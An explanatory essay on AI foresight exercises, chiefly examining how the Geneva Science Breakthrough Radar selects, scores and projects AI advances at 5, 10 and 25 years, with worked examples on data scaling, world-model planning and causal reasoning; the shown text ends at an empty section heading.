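# Expected breakthroughs in AI research over the next five to twenty-five years

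## What foresight exercises are and what they claim

A foresight exercise is an organised attempt to describe possible futures of a field, usually by gathering expert views, so that people can make better decisions now. Governments, foundations and scientific societies regularly ask researchers what their fields may achieve over the next 5, 10 or 25 years, and publish the answers. Many recent exercises cover artificial intelligence (AI). They list significant advances as "breakthroughs", and each uses its own criteria for what counts as one.

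One such exercise is the Science Breakthrough Radar ("the Radar"), which the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, has published since 2021. Committees of researchers discuss what they expect at 5, 10 and 25 years, and the Radar's short briefs on each topic are based on these discussions. GESDA (2025) released the 2026 edition in October 2025. The 25-year entry on science in its AI brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI systems that autonomously generate and test theories, simulate virtual organisms and link abstract reasoning to physical experiments. According to the entry, around 2050 "AI becomes the curator of numerous scientific disciplines".

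It is hard to tell at first what kind of claim this is, because the sentence is in the present tense, like a statement of fact, but the brief attaches no probability to it. Nor does the brief specify how many disciplines would be "numerous", or how much an AI system must do unaided before its work counts as autonomous. *The future of fundamental science* (2026), published in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* in February, argues for "graded autonomy", in which AI systems run the whole cycle of scientific work at machine speed but stay tied to human priorities and to mechanisms that people can verify. Two careful readers in 2050 could have all the facts and still disagree about whether science of that sort made the Radar's sentence true.

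GESDA's *About the Science Breakthrough Radar* describes the Radar's trends as "not absolute predictions" and adds that they may develop in unforeseen ways. The entry on AI and science is a projection, meaning any statement about a future advance, with or without a date or a probability. A forecast is a projection that names a defined event and gives a date or a probability, so that someone can later check it.

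### Foresight, forecasting and related methods

The OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), a guide for senior officials, defines strategic foresight as the structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures to inform decisions. The UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) gives a typical example. To explore how Britain's food system might change over ten years, the Food Standards Agency invited 300 people from universities, government, industry and the voluntary sector to take part in a Delphi survey, which questions experts in repeated rounds. The agency used the answers to focus its research programme for the next two years.

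The OECD describes forecasting as the attempt to predict a single "correct" version of the future from evidence and probability. According to the Government Office for Science, most forecasting models extend past trends. Analysts can vary the assumptions to get high, medium and low results, but the model keeps a fixed picture of how the system works, so it becomes less reliable as the world changes. In AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The OECD's contrast between forecasting and foresight is a little too sharp for a forecast like this one, because a median leaves half of the probability for later years and so also covers many futures. The more important difference is that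 a forecaster commits to something that events can count for or against.

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for emerging trends and weak signals, which are early signs of change that may or may not grow. The European Innovation Council, which funds risky new technologies for the EU, has scanned its own funded projects and strongest proposals. *Research Trends April*, a research newsletter from Aarhus University, describes the resulting signals as "not predictions or funding priorities". The practice is widespread, and the OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025.

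Roadmapping starts with a goal and works back through the stages needed to reach it. A government that has promised net zero emissions by 2050, for instance, can identify which research results and policies it needs in each decade before then. Every roadmap therefore reflects the preferences of whoever chose the goal.

Scenario writers describe several different futures for comparison and need not rank them by likelihood. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) explains a common technique, in which writers pick two important uncertainties, cross them as the axes of a chart, and describe the world in each quarter. The guide's example crosses Britain's position in innovation (leader or follower) with the openness of nations (open or closed). *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD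 working paper that does not represent the organisation's official views, describes several possible futures for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, presents four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to faster progress.

A projection's horizon is how far into the future it applies. Many projections describe a trend, a direction of development with no threshold that would count as reaching it. For example, the Radar's five-year entry on generative AI (models that produce text, images, video or code) projects "continued improvement of generative models using current architectures", which any gain, however small, would fulfil.

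### Two senses of "non-prescriptive"

Publishers of foresight often stress their neutrality. In an introduction to the Radar, GESDA declined to take sides on whether the breakthroughs in it are desirable. GESDA's *The Value of Science Anticipation* presents the foundation as an honest broker that refrains, as far as possible, from projecting its own "normative or preferred visions of the future". Authors can be neutral about whether an advance would be good and still make firm claims about whether it will happen, or do the reverse.

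Sarma and colleagues, in their review for the American research organisation RAND, endorse no forecast or scenario and decline to tell decision-makers which values to put first. They do make eight recommendations, however. Two of these are that governments should fund independent tests of AI capabilities and should decide in advance which events would make them rethink their plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

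The median of 2047 in the Grace survey is the respondents' collective forecast of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. It doesn't cover whether anyone should want such machines or what anyone should do about them.

GESDA aims for restraint on both counts and mostly keeps to it, but its AI brief has lapses. The passage on robots with bodies and senses includes the line "Safety boundaries must be set" and advises against training methods that reward pure survival. The 25-year entry on AI foundations projects that models aligned with human values and democratic ideals will become standard. That might happen, but the brief gives no reason to think it likelier than the opposite, and it reads more like a hope than an expectation. GESDA itself warns that people who look at the future through their own values distort their sense of what is possible or probable. Its score for each topic,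 the Anticipation Potential, also involves a judgement, because it rates how much the topic merits attention now and is not a probability.

### Why the horizons run from 5 to 25 years

Public institutions plan years ahead. The Government Office for Science tells officials to look beyond the next election and policy cycle, to 10 or 20 years or more. Research funding is also set for several years at a time. The proposed next EU budget runs from 2028 to 2034, so a priority that enters it now will shape laboratories into the middle of the next decade. *Governance of Emerging Technologies*, from SwissCore, the Swiss research liaison office in Brussels, describes a policy cycle in which horizon scanning is most useful at the start, when officials are still identifying needs, and of little use once they are comparing ways to act. Foresight work therefore has to be done before the cycle begins.

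Laws and international agreements take time too. Governments adopted the UN Sustainable Development Goals in 2015 with a deadline of 2030, and Britain's target of net zero emissions by 2050 became law in 2019. A few legislatures have made it compulsory to study the long term. According to the OECD, Finnish law requires regular foresight studies, and Iceland's public finance law calls for regular reports to parliament on large-scale, slow-building changes.

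New technologies can also take decades to move from the laboratory into use. GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* reports that scientists began talking to policy-makers and regulators a quarter of a century ago about babies with three genetic parents, a technique that spares children lethal diseases of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The births it reports came in 2025. On that evidence, 25 years is a reasonable time to allow for a technology that needs new medical rules, ethical debate and public consent.

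AI has moved too fast for an annual reporting cycle. The International AI Safety Report needed two updates between its first and second editions, and Sarma and colleagues counted four leading laboratories that released major new models within 25 days in November and December 2025. GESDA itself finds it "extraordinarily difficult to know what's coming next" in AI. It applies the same three horizons to all 43 topics in the 2026 edition, from ecology to mathematics, so the 25-year horizon in the AI brief is not evidence that AI researchers can see that far ahead.

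### The AI terms that the projections use

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs made up of layers of simple processing units, trained on very large numbers of examples. Whenever the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units, called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a network for images, early layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Engineers do not write the rules by hand. The method is called deep learning because the network has many layers.

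A language model is a network that developers train on enormous amounts of text, at first to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Most of today's leading models use a design from 2017, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network give more weight to the most relevant parts of the input at each step. Sarma and colleagues had three such models draft most of the prose of their review, then had to remove wrong publication years, outdated facts and references to nonexistent papers.

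Scaling means improving AI models by using more computing power, data and parameters with broadly the same methods. Studies since 2020 have found that prediction error falls smoothly as computing power grows, with each tenfold increase cutting it by roughly the same proportion. Sarma and colleagues count this pattern among the few inputs to AI forecasting with real predictive value. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 more of the gains have come from further training after the initial stage, and from extra computing power at the time of use, when "reasoning" systems work through intermediate steps before they answer. It is debatable whether this is still scaling or a new method, and the answer affects how one reads the Radar's forecast of significant advances in alternatives to "brute-force scaling" within five years.

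Agents are AI systems that act in the world with limited human oversight, for example by operating a computer to complete a task with many steps. Projections about agents often involve a world model, an AI system's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict the results of actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a world model as one that takes the history of an agent's interactions with its environment, and optionally a planned sequence of actions, and predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may change. A robot could use one to compare two ways of lifting a cup before it moves. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that the model must estimate what the agent cannot observe, revise that estimate as new observations arrive, and predict what changes when the agent intervenes. Both definitions describe what a model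 does and leave open how it is built, so its predictions may be pixels, objects or expected rewards. A system that generates convincing video could qualify only if the video represents how the setting of a task would develop. GESDA projects that agents will have "deeper hierarchical world models" in ten years. Anyone checking this projection would first have to settle what depth means and how to measure it.

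Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most contested term. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, but *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds no agreed definition. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI, while the researcher Tim Dettmers denies that anyone will ever achieve AGI. More evidence may not settle the matter. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides in a 2023 dispute over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of general intelligence largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether that counted as general intelligence.

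The choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades. In the Grace survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to put the machines to work, was 2116. The Radar's 25-year horizon ends between the two. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation disagree widely. GESDA's brief avoids the term AGI and projects "human-like capabilities in manipulation and exploration" for AI with a body, which is no easier to define.

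### The exercises and the events to compare them with

The five-year horizon of the Radar's first edition, from 2021, ended in 2026, so what its contributors and other experts expected can be compared with events up to December 2026. The Radar covers AI at three horizons and attaches no probabilities to its entries. Japan's national Delphi surveys come closer to forecasting, because they give a year for each advance. AI researchers have written roadmaps and panel reports about their own field. NATO has published an assessment of technology trends to 2045, while the scenarios in the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues stop at 2030. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the organisers of the Science4Cast competition use software to find emerging topics in research papers. In surveys such as the one by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers are asked for dates and probabilities.

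## How the Geneva Science Breakthrough Radar finds and scores breakthroughs

The Swiss and Geneva governments set up GESDA in September 2019 as a public-private partnership. GESDA's *Acknowledgements* for the 2026 edition lists the Swiss Confederation, the Canton of Geneva and the City of Geneva as founders and public contributors. GESDA developed the Radar with the Fondation pour Genève and the open-access publisher Frontiers, and launched it at its first summit in October 2021 (GESDA, 2021).

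GESDA intended the Radar for diplomats, philanthropists, entrepreneurs and the general public. According to GESDA's *Proceedings of the 2021 Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipation Summit*, its vice-chairman, Patrick Aebischer, wanted policy-makers to hear about discoveries early enough to write good rules for them. He said scientists could describe the trends but were not the right people to decide which uses of a discovery to prevent. He called the first Radar a beta version that GESDA would revise every year.

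By 2026, GESDA's stated ambition for the Radar had grown. According to its *The Anticipation Summit*, leaders can use the Radar to detect weak signals early and to align national, corporate and philanthropic agendas with credible outlooks from frontier science. A ministry that allocates funding on this basis would want to know how likely each advance is, but GESDA does not ask the researchers who describe the advances.

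### From topic to published brief

GESDA began choosing topics in 2020, when it brought together 68 experts, held nine workshops and interviewed more than 22 scientists. These discussions produced a long list of topics, from which its academic moderators and board picked those that deserved structured treatment (GESDA, 2022). Later topics have come from GESDA's monthly digest of research news, suggestions from its board and wider community, and essays it invites researchers to write on trends the Radar does not yet cover.

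Each topic has an Anticipation Committee of researchers, whose academic chair works with GESDA to choose the sub-topics. For the 2026 edition, GESDA added 13 committees, including one on advanced AI, bringing the total to more than 30. The AI committee chose four sub-fields: generative AI, world-modelling and embodied AI (AI with a physical or simulated body), AI for science, and AI foundations.

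The committee then meets for an Anticipation Workshop, which takes place online and lasts two to four hours. In its current description of the method, GESDA lists three questions that participants receive in advance:

- What key research opportunities and potential breakthroughs lie ahead in the field?
- What theoretical and practical challenges must researchers overcome to get there?
- When might they meet these challenges over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and with what consequences for the field?

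The chair asks a lead discussant for each sub-field to present briefly, then opens the discussion to everyone. The questions reflect what GESDA calls its "opportunity-driven rather than narrowly risk-focused" approach. They cover when researchers might overcome an obstacle, but not how likely this is or what would happen if they never did. Participants can raise doubts, but the questions don't require them to.

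GESDA's *Workshops* lists 13 names for the meeting on the future of AI research, including the AI researchers Pascale Fung and Yejin Choi and GESDA's head of science anticipation, Martin Müller. A workshop of two to four hours leaves 10 to 20 minutes, including presentations, for each of the 12 combinations of four sub-fields and three horizons. That is enough time to collect opinions, but not to work through the evidence for a 25-year projection.

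GESDA publishes the names of those who attend the meetings but, in the spirit of the Chatham House Rule, does not say who said what. This is meant to encourage frank conversation between peers, and senior researchers may well speculate more freely as a result. However, people outside the meeting cannot tell which of the 13 participants expected what, so they cannot check later whose expectations were more accurate.

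GESDA's science writers turn the discussion into a draft, called a Breakthrough Brief. All participants may review and edit it, and the chair approves the final version for open-access publication. In earlier editions, GESDA asked one to three "scientific moderators" per topic to update existing briefs each year. It now publishes briefs on a rolling basis.

GESDA says the workshops are meant to set out the range of potential futures for a field, not to agree on the most likely one, and that it carries divergent views forward without reconciling them. The AI brief reports two such disagreements. Some researchers think highly abstract reasoning by AI must always be reducible to language or symbols, so that people can follow it, and others disagree. Researchers also debate whether methods based on language models can handle images and three-dimensional worlds.

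Both debates appear in the text under the timeline for embodied AI. The timelines, which most readers will look at first, have one description per horizon and no dissenting versions. The brief also doesn't include the number of participants on each side. A Delphi survey would at least give the spread of answers, but here the only evidence of disagreement is the writers' wording.

GESDA also holds a few multi-day meetings each year, where 20 to 30 researchers from neighbouring fields develop broad concepts such as "Planetarised Humanity". In its Sense-Making Labs, scholars from the social sciences and humanities discuss what the anticipated advances on a topic could mean for people and societies. The dated projections for each topic come from the workshops.

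### What counts as a breakthrough

In the 2022 edition, GESDA defined a breakthrough as an advance with strong scientific momentum at the 5, 10 and 25-year horizons and a high potential impact on people, society and the planet. It set no threshold for momentum or impact, and the definition does not cover how likely an advance is to succeed. An advance can have momentum because many laboratories are working on it and still fail for a reason none of them has found.

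A breakthrough in the Radar is an entry in a template. Each topic has four sub-fields, and each sub-field has one entry at each of the three horizons, which makes 12 entries per topic. The first edition covered 18 topics and so had 216 entries, the number of "major science breakthroughs" that GESDA announced at the launch in 2021.

Later totals are also multiples of 12. GESDA has reported 324 breakthroughs (27 times 12) and later, on its page for the Radar, 348 (29 times 12). It reported 42 and 40 topics alongside these totals, which is too many for 12 breakthroughs each. However, the graphic on GESDA's list of workshops shows 29 numbered topics, which would account for the 348. The remaining topics were probably invited essays, since GESDA says that these carry no explicit time horizons.

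The total therefore measures how many topics GESDA has put through its template, and it would not rise if science sped up. A field where little is expected for 20 years gets four five-year entries, just like a field that is changing every month. An entry can also cover several advances. The 25-year entry for embodied AI covers human-like manipulation, advanced self-awareness, robust causal reasoning and systems that teach themselves new skills, any of which could arrive without the others.

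### How the Anticipation Potential works

The Radar's main graphic is a star with a point for each topic. According to GESDA, the length of each point shows the topic's Anticipation Potential. GESDA calculates this score from a survey of researchers, most of whom did not attend the workshops. It has changed the formula at least twice.

The 2022 survey had six questions. For each of the four sub-fields, respondents estimated when significant advances would come, how much the work depended on several disciplines converging, how pervasive and how disruptive the results would be, and how aware people outside the field were of the work. The last question was about the "existential impact" of the topic as a whole, meaning its potential to change what it means to be human, how people interact in society, or the sustainability of the planet.

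GESDA averaged the answers to each question and converted the timing from years to a score between 1 and 10. It then inverted the scores for timing and awareness, so that an earlier date and a lower awareness both gave a higher number. Convergence, pervasiveness and disruptiveness were averaged into a single "transformational effect". The final formula was:

Score = 0.75 × (timing + transformational effect + awareness) ÷ 3 + 0.25 × existential impact

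All four dimensions have equal weight, because existential impact gets 25% and the other three split the remaining 75% evenly. GESDA reported that it had tested how robust the relative results were to changes in the weights.

GESDA (2024) described a different score with three elements: the uncertainty of breakthroughs over the next 25 years, how much they would transform science, society and the planet, and the opportunity for multilateral action now. Awareness and timing were no longer separate elements. GESDA used the same three elements for the 2026 edition.

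The current version, which GESDA developed with Edouard Machery, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh, has two dimensions. One is the significance of possible advances, which gives equal weight to their impact on research and their impact on people, societies and the planet. GESDA chose this weighting because it thinks researchers are best placed to judge effects on research. Impact on research is judged by whether the advances could produce methods or findings that other disciplines can use, reshape the field's own concepts, open new areas of study, or bring disparate phenomena under one explanation.

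The second dimension is the potential for impactful action in the present. Half of it is the timespan, the horizon at which respondents expect major advances, on a scale that runs from "now" through 5, 10 and 25 years to "beyond 25 years". The other half is the openness of the field, which is high when several research directions are still possible, the theory is unsettled and the methods can still grow. A simple average of the two dimensions gives the score:

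Score = (significance + potential for action) ÷ 2

An invented topic, AI that translates animal calls, shows how the two formulas differ. Suppose that in the 2022 survey its transformational effect averages 7 out of 10 (8 for convergence, 6 for pervasiveness and 7 for disruptiveness) and its existential impact averages 5. Few people outside the field know about it, so its awareness score is 3, which becomes 8 after inversion. In the current survey, which uses a scale from 0 to 1, suppose it averages 0.65 for research impact, 0.5 for impact on people, societies and the planet, and 0.7 for openness. Its significance is the average of the first two, 0.575.

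The advances differ only in when they arrive. The example assumes that both versions convert dates to scores in even steps. In the 2022 version, an advance five years away then scores 8.2 after inversion and one 25 years away scores 1. In the current version, the scores are 0.25 and 0.75.

| Invented topic | Advances expected in 5 years | Advances expected in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: timing, after inversion | 8.2 | 1.0 |
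| 2022: average of timing, transformational effect and awareness | 7.73 | 5.33 |
| 2022: final score, out of 10 | 7.05 | 5.25 |
| Current: timespan | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Current: potential for action | 0.475 | 0.725 |
| Current: final score, out of 1 | 0.525 | 0.65 |

Moving the same advances from 5 to 25 years away lowers the score by 1.8 points out of 10 under the 2022 formula but raises it by 0.125 points out of 1 under the current one. Two topics that differed only in their expected dates would therefore have swapped places on the graphic.

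In 2022 GESDA reasoned that closer timing implied "a greater need for anticipation". It now says that the metric measures "scope for action, not urgency", arguing that more distant advances are less urgent but leave more room to shape them before their direction settles. Measuring scope for action is reasonable for a foundation that wants diplomats to act early. But it means that an advance due next year counts for less than an equally significant one due in 2060, so the score is a poor guide to what governments should prepare for first.

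A reader could easily miss the change. GESDA's introduction to the 2026 edition still describes the score as helping it identify where researchers feel "an urgency to anticipate" changes. The AI brief now displays the two current dimensions, but the commentary beside them explains the scores by maturity, awareness, uncertainty and the need for multilateral cooperation, which are criteria from the earlier versions. According to that commentary, generative AI scores low because the field is already mature and its impact is relatively clear.

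In early commentary on the score, GESDA said quantum effects in biology deserved more attention because the field was uncertain and little known, even though it expected no major breakthrough there for two decades. Ocean stewardship had the highest Anticipation Potential, with an average time to maturity of 10 to 15 years. The 2022 formula gave awareness and timing equal weight, so an obscure topic could outrank a nearer and better-known one.

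Because the current formula averages the two dimensions, a low value in one does not cancel a high value in the other. A topic that respondents thought would have no significance could still score 0.5 if its advances lay beyond 25 years and its field was completely open. Timespan alone makes up a quarter of the score, as much as the impact on people, societies and the planet together.

GESDA says the current metric is comparable from year to year, but that can only be true from this version onwards. *Futures Research*, an entry on the study of the future, scored 0.519 in 2024 and 0.6073 in 2025. GESDA used the same three elements in both years, but it had replaced the committee and the sub-fields, and an earlier graphic has "Prediction, Foresight and Futures Literacy" in the same position. The rise might mean that researchers think the topic matters more, or only that they were rating something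 else.

### Who answers the survey

For the 2022 survey, GESDA contacted 8,680 researchers between April and June. It selected them with help from Frontiers, based on citation and publication records, expertise in the Radar's topics and, as far as possible, location. It received replies from 743 scientists in 70 countries. GESDA reported a response rate of around 6.3%, but 743 out of 8,680 is 8.6%, so at least one of the three published figures is wrong or refers to a different count.

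By either figure, more than nine in ten of those invited did not answer. GESDA's graphic for that year has 28 topics, so if each respondent rated one topic, each score was based on about 27 people on average. The larger numbers that GESDA publishes are cumulative. The 2,390 researchers it cited when it released the 2026 edition cover all topics and all years since the first Radar.

GESDA listed three limitations in 2022:

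- A small group from its academic community chose the topics, which are therefore biased towards the research interests, worldviews and concerns of that group.
- The workshops and the survey do not represent any defined population of experts. GESDA says that it wanted a diversity of opinions and cast a wide net.
- Participants tend to be senior scientists based in Europe or North America. GESDA's figures by host institution include 193 scientists in the United States and 6 in South Korea.

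GESDA attributed the third bias partly to its subject matter, because frontier research happens "only in the most advanced laboratories". In AI, many of those laboratories belong to companies. At the launch, Aebischer said that private institutions had recruited some of the top AI researchers and that GESDA needed to bring them into the discussion. Selecting respondents by citations and publications makes that harder, because it favours people with long academic careers over engineers who publish little.

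The list omits two further limits. Respondents rate the importance of their own field, and few are likely to think it deserves little attention. Under the current method, GESDA also briefs them on the relevant workshop, including the four sub-fields and the main developments its participants anticipated. The survey reaches more people than the workshop, but the briefing means it is not an independent check on the workshop's conclusions. Respondents who think the committee picked the wrong four sub-fields can still score only those four.

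### Predictions and anticipation

GESDA has never settled on how much confidence it wants readers to place in the Radar. At the 2021 launch, the moderator, Nanjira Sambuli, spoke of "216 breakthroughs predicted". Michael Hengartner, president of the board that oversees Switzerland's federal institutes of technology, replied that "we are not making predictions about the future" and that the Radar only sketched possible scenarios. In the press release for the launch, GESDA's chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, promised a picture of "what could be, or will be".

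A year later, GESDA twice used the phrase "breakthrough predictions at 5, 10 and 25 years" in its account of its method, and the phrase was still on its website in 2025. The press release for the 2026 edition went further and described the advances in critical areas as "not merely theoretical possibilities, but imminent realities", although that edition also carries GESDA's disclaimer about absolute predictions.

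In the foreword to GESDA's report on the 2025 summit, director general Marilyne Andersen credits the Radar with anticipating conversational AI in 2021, a year before ChatGPT became famous (GESDA, 2025). One success proves little if the entries are only possibilities, because some on a list of 216 will come true. To take credit for them as predictions, GESDA should also count those that fail, which the foreword does not do.

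The difference matters more for the five-year entries of 2021 than for the 25-year entries, which nobody can check yet. Hengartner's word "scenarios" doesn't quite fit the entries either, because the Radar has only one description for each sub-field and horizon. To someone who reads only the timelines, each description looks like a forecast without a probability.

### The High-Level Review

GESDA launched an outside review of the Radar at its October 2025 summit (GESDA, 2025). Hengartner said that GESDA "would be remiss if we didn't use our own technology on ourselves". Stephen Toope, president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, chaired the ten-member panel. Its other members included the presidents of EPFL in Lausanne and the University of Tokyo, the chief technology officer of Sony, and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The panel began with a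 private workshop, where it heard from two committee chairs, Robin Lovell-Badge and Christian Happi, and from a UN official who spoke about the gap between scientists and policy-makers.

The panel held its main meeting in February 2026. GESDA had asked it to examine whether the topics cover the most transformational areas of research, how well the method identifies future breakthroughs, whether the Radar can adapt to new ideas, whether its format serves its purpose, and how well GESDA engages researchers around the world. The review of the method could include checking past entries against what later happened, but GESDA does not mention such a check.

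GESDA reports that the review produced "a series of expert recommendations" but does not list them on its page about the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the panel criticised the Radar or what it wanted GESDA to change. Between the review and November 2026, GESDA replaced the five scientific platforms with five themes, including "Designing Machine Realities" for computing and AI, and introduced the current formula for the Anticipation Potential. GESDA does not link either change to the panel's advice in its account of the new method.

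## What the Geneva Radar projects for AI at 5, 10 and 25 years

GESDA released the 2026 edition of the Radar in October 2025, so its horizons end in about 2030, 2035 and 2050. The table paraphrases GESDA's projections for the four AI sub-fields.

| Sub-field | 5 years (about 2030) | 10 years (about 2035) | 25 years (about 2050) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Models with current designs keep improving and use data more efficiently. Synthetic data is in wide use. New designs learn from smaller, more varied datasets, and models begin to produce truly novel data. | Models combine more kinds of information, possibly with world models and physical experience. Ethical alignment methods come into practical use and public trust grows. | Systems show adaptive creativity and generate their own scenarios, which helps to produce breakthroughs in science, the arts and society. Academia and industry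 collaborate in new ways. |
| World-modelling and embodied AI | Researchers combine vision, sound and language with rudimentary world models in simulations. Robots make early progress in reasoning and planning. | Agents have deeper, hierarchical world models, plan better in open-ended tasks and cope with more situations outside their training. Robots learn continually from their senses. | AI with a body matches humans at handling objects and exploring, with advanced self-awareness. Systems experiment on their own to find new skills. |
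| AI for science | AI speeds up discovery in data-rich fields such as astronomy and genomics by automating analysis and the design of experiments. | Some areas of research routinely use AI for digital experiments and for generating hypotheses. | AI generates and tests theories autonomously, simulates organisms and connects reasoning to physical experiments. It curates many disciplines and begins to contribute foundational principles. |
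| AI foundations | Models built around actions and their effects are more robust and show causal reasoning. Designers begin to build in ethical and safety constraints. | New representations replace models based on correlation. AI reasons more deeply about causes and about what would have happened otherwise. | Models aligned with human values and democratic ideals are standard. Philosophy and ethics are core parts of AI research. |

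GESDA held its next summit on 14 and 15 October 2026. The event page mentions no new edition of the Radar, and in November the AI brief still had the same twelve entries. GESDA had changed the scores beside them but not the projections.

Some entries are hard to reconcile. Under AI foundations, the brief projects causal reasoning by about 2030, but under embodied AI it projects "robust causal reasoning" only in about 2050, once AI systems have a firm grounding in the physical world. Both can be right if the 2030 reasoning is weaker, but the brief includes no measure of how strong it would be. The ten-year projection that ethical alignment methods will reach practical deployment is similarly vague. Developers have trained chatbots on human ratings of their answers since 2022, so on a loose reading this had already happened when GESDA published the projection, though the committee presumably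 meant something stronger.

The Radar often uses adjectives in place of probabilities. In its comments on the scores, GESDA puts significant advances in world-modelling close to ten years away and calls them highly uncertain. This explains why the five-year entry for that sub-field has only "basic" data, "rudimentary" world models and "early" advances. Readers of GESDA's publicity could easily miss this caution. In *AI in 2026*, an article for GESDA's website, John Heilprin (2026) wrote that the Radar maps how scientific capability is "likely to evolve". He also listed the AI foundations sub-field under the title "Governance, coordination, and oversight", although the paragraph he quoted is about deep learning and its limits.

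### Data efficiency and synthetic data

The projections for generative AI start from a worry about data. A model's prediction error falls as its training data grows, but ever more slowly. Researchers often describe the pattern with a formula in which N is the amount of data, and k and a are constants that they measure:

Error = k × N^(−a)

If a is 0.1 (an illustrative value), halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data. A developer who has already used most of the good text on the internet cannot find that much more. A method with an a of 0.2 would need only 32 times as much. Data efficiency means getting more improvement from each example, which in this formula means a larger a or a smaller k.

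According to GESDA, current text-based models are orders of magnitude less data-efficient than humans. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by the age of ten, while developers train leading language models on trillions. But this count leaves out everything the child sees, touches and tries. Part of the gap may therefore come from the kind of data rather than the method of learning, which is one argument for giving AI a body.

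Synthetic data is data that a computer generates rather than records from the world. The simplest way to make it, which GESDA calls "vanilla" data synthesis, is to have a model write text and then train another model on that text. This tends to lose information. If a rare case makes up one in 1,000 of the examples a model produces, a sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing it (0.999^1000), and a new model trained only on that sample would never learn it. The new model also picks up the first model's mistakes.

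An outside check can prevent this. If a model attempts 10,000 mathematics problems and gets 5% right, a program that recognises correct answers will keep 500 solutions. Training on those can improve the model, because the checking program has added information the model lacked. The same approach works for computer code, which either passes its tests or fails, and for robots in a physics simulator. It does not work well for essays or political advice, where no program can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. GESDA's five-year projection of "truly novel data" is therefore much more plausible in some subjects than in others, a distinction the brief does not make.

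### Planning with world models

A robot that uses a world model to plan how to put a cup on a shelf first estimates the state of its surroundings from its sensors. It then generates many possible sequences of movements, uses the world model to predict where each one would leave the cup, and scores the results against the goal. It carries out the first movement of the best sequence, then estimates the state again and repeats the planning.

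If the robot gets a new goal, such as putting the cup in the sink, only the scoring has to change, because the robot's knowledge of how cups move stays the same. This is why GESDA links world models to zero-shot generalisation, which means succeeding at a task without any training examples of it.

GESDA is cautious about dates partly because small errors build up. If the model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, a plan of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of going as predicted. Looking again after each movement helps the robot correct its plan, but doesn't undo mistakes such as dropping a cup.

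The other is the number of possible plans. With ten possible movements at each of 20 steps, the robot has 10^20 sequences to compare. The "hierarchical" models in the ten-year entry could reduce this number. A robot could first choose a chain of four intermediate goals, such as "hand on cup", from ten candidates for each, which makes 10,000 chains. It could then plan five movements towards each chosen goal, which adds 4 × 100,000 sequences. A computer can make the resulting 410,000 comparisons quickly. The hard part is learning good intermediate goals, because a poor set can rule out the best plan.

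GESDA's 25-year entry goes well beyond planning to include "advanced self-awareness", which the brief does not define. Many robots already have a kind of self-awareness, because they track the position and condition of their own limbs. If the committee meant consciousness, the brief does not describe how world models would lead to it.

### Causal and counterfactual reasoning

The AI foundations entries depend on the difference between correlation and causation. An invented example of 400 hospital patients shows how much the two can differ. In it, doctors gave a drug mostly to patients with severe cases.

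| Patients who recovered | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 90 of 150 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 48 of 50 (96%) | 135 of 150 (90%) |
| All cases | 138 of 200 (69%) | 155 of 200 (77.5%) |

A system that had learned only the overall correlation would conclude that the drug is harmful, because patients who took it recovered less often. Yet it helped in both severe and mild cases. The useful question is about an intervention: how many patients would recover if doctors gave the drug to everyone? Half of the 400 patients had severe cases, so, if severity is the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choice and recovery, the answer is:

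P(recovery if everyone takes the drug) = 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.78

The same sum for giving the drug to no one comes to 0.65, so the drug raises recovery by 13 percentage points, although the raw figures show a fall of 8.5. The table alone doesn't show that patients need to be separated by severity. That knowledge has to come from experiments or from an understanding of how hospitals work.

Counterfactual questions are harder still, because they concern a particular case that has already happened. Suppose a severely ill patient went without a drug and did not recover, and we want to know whether she would have recovered with it. Of every 100 untreated patients, 60 do not recover, and the drug raises the number of recoveries by 20. If the drug never harms anyone, it would have saved 20 of those 60, so the chance that it would have saved her is one in three. Without that assumption, the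 chance could be anywhere from one in three to certainty, because the drug might save many patients while harming others. Even a perfect clinical trial could not narrow this range, so an AI system would need a model of how the drug works in the body.

GESDA expects progress from "intervention-centric" models, which learn from the effects of actions as well as from recorded data. In its brief *AI foundations*, GESDA claims that large language models lack causal and counterfactual reasoning. That is too strong, because such models can write out calculations like the one above, which are common in textbooks. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that they are unreliable on causal problems unlike any in their training. The brief has no test that would distinguish the two claims, so readers can't tell when the five-year projection of AI that "displays causal reasoning" has come true.

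### How AI is supposed to speed up science

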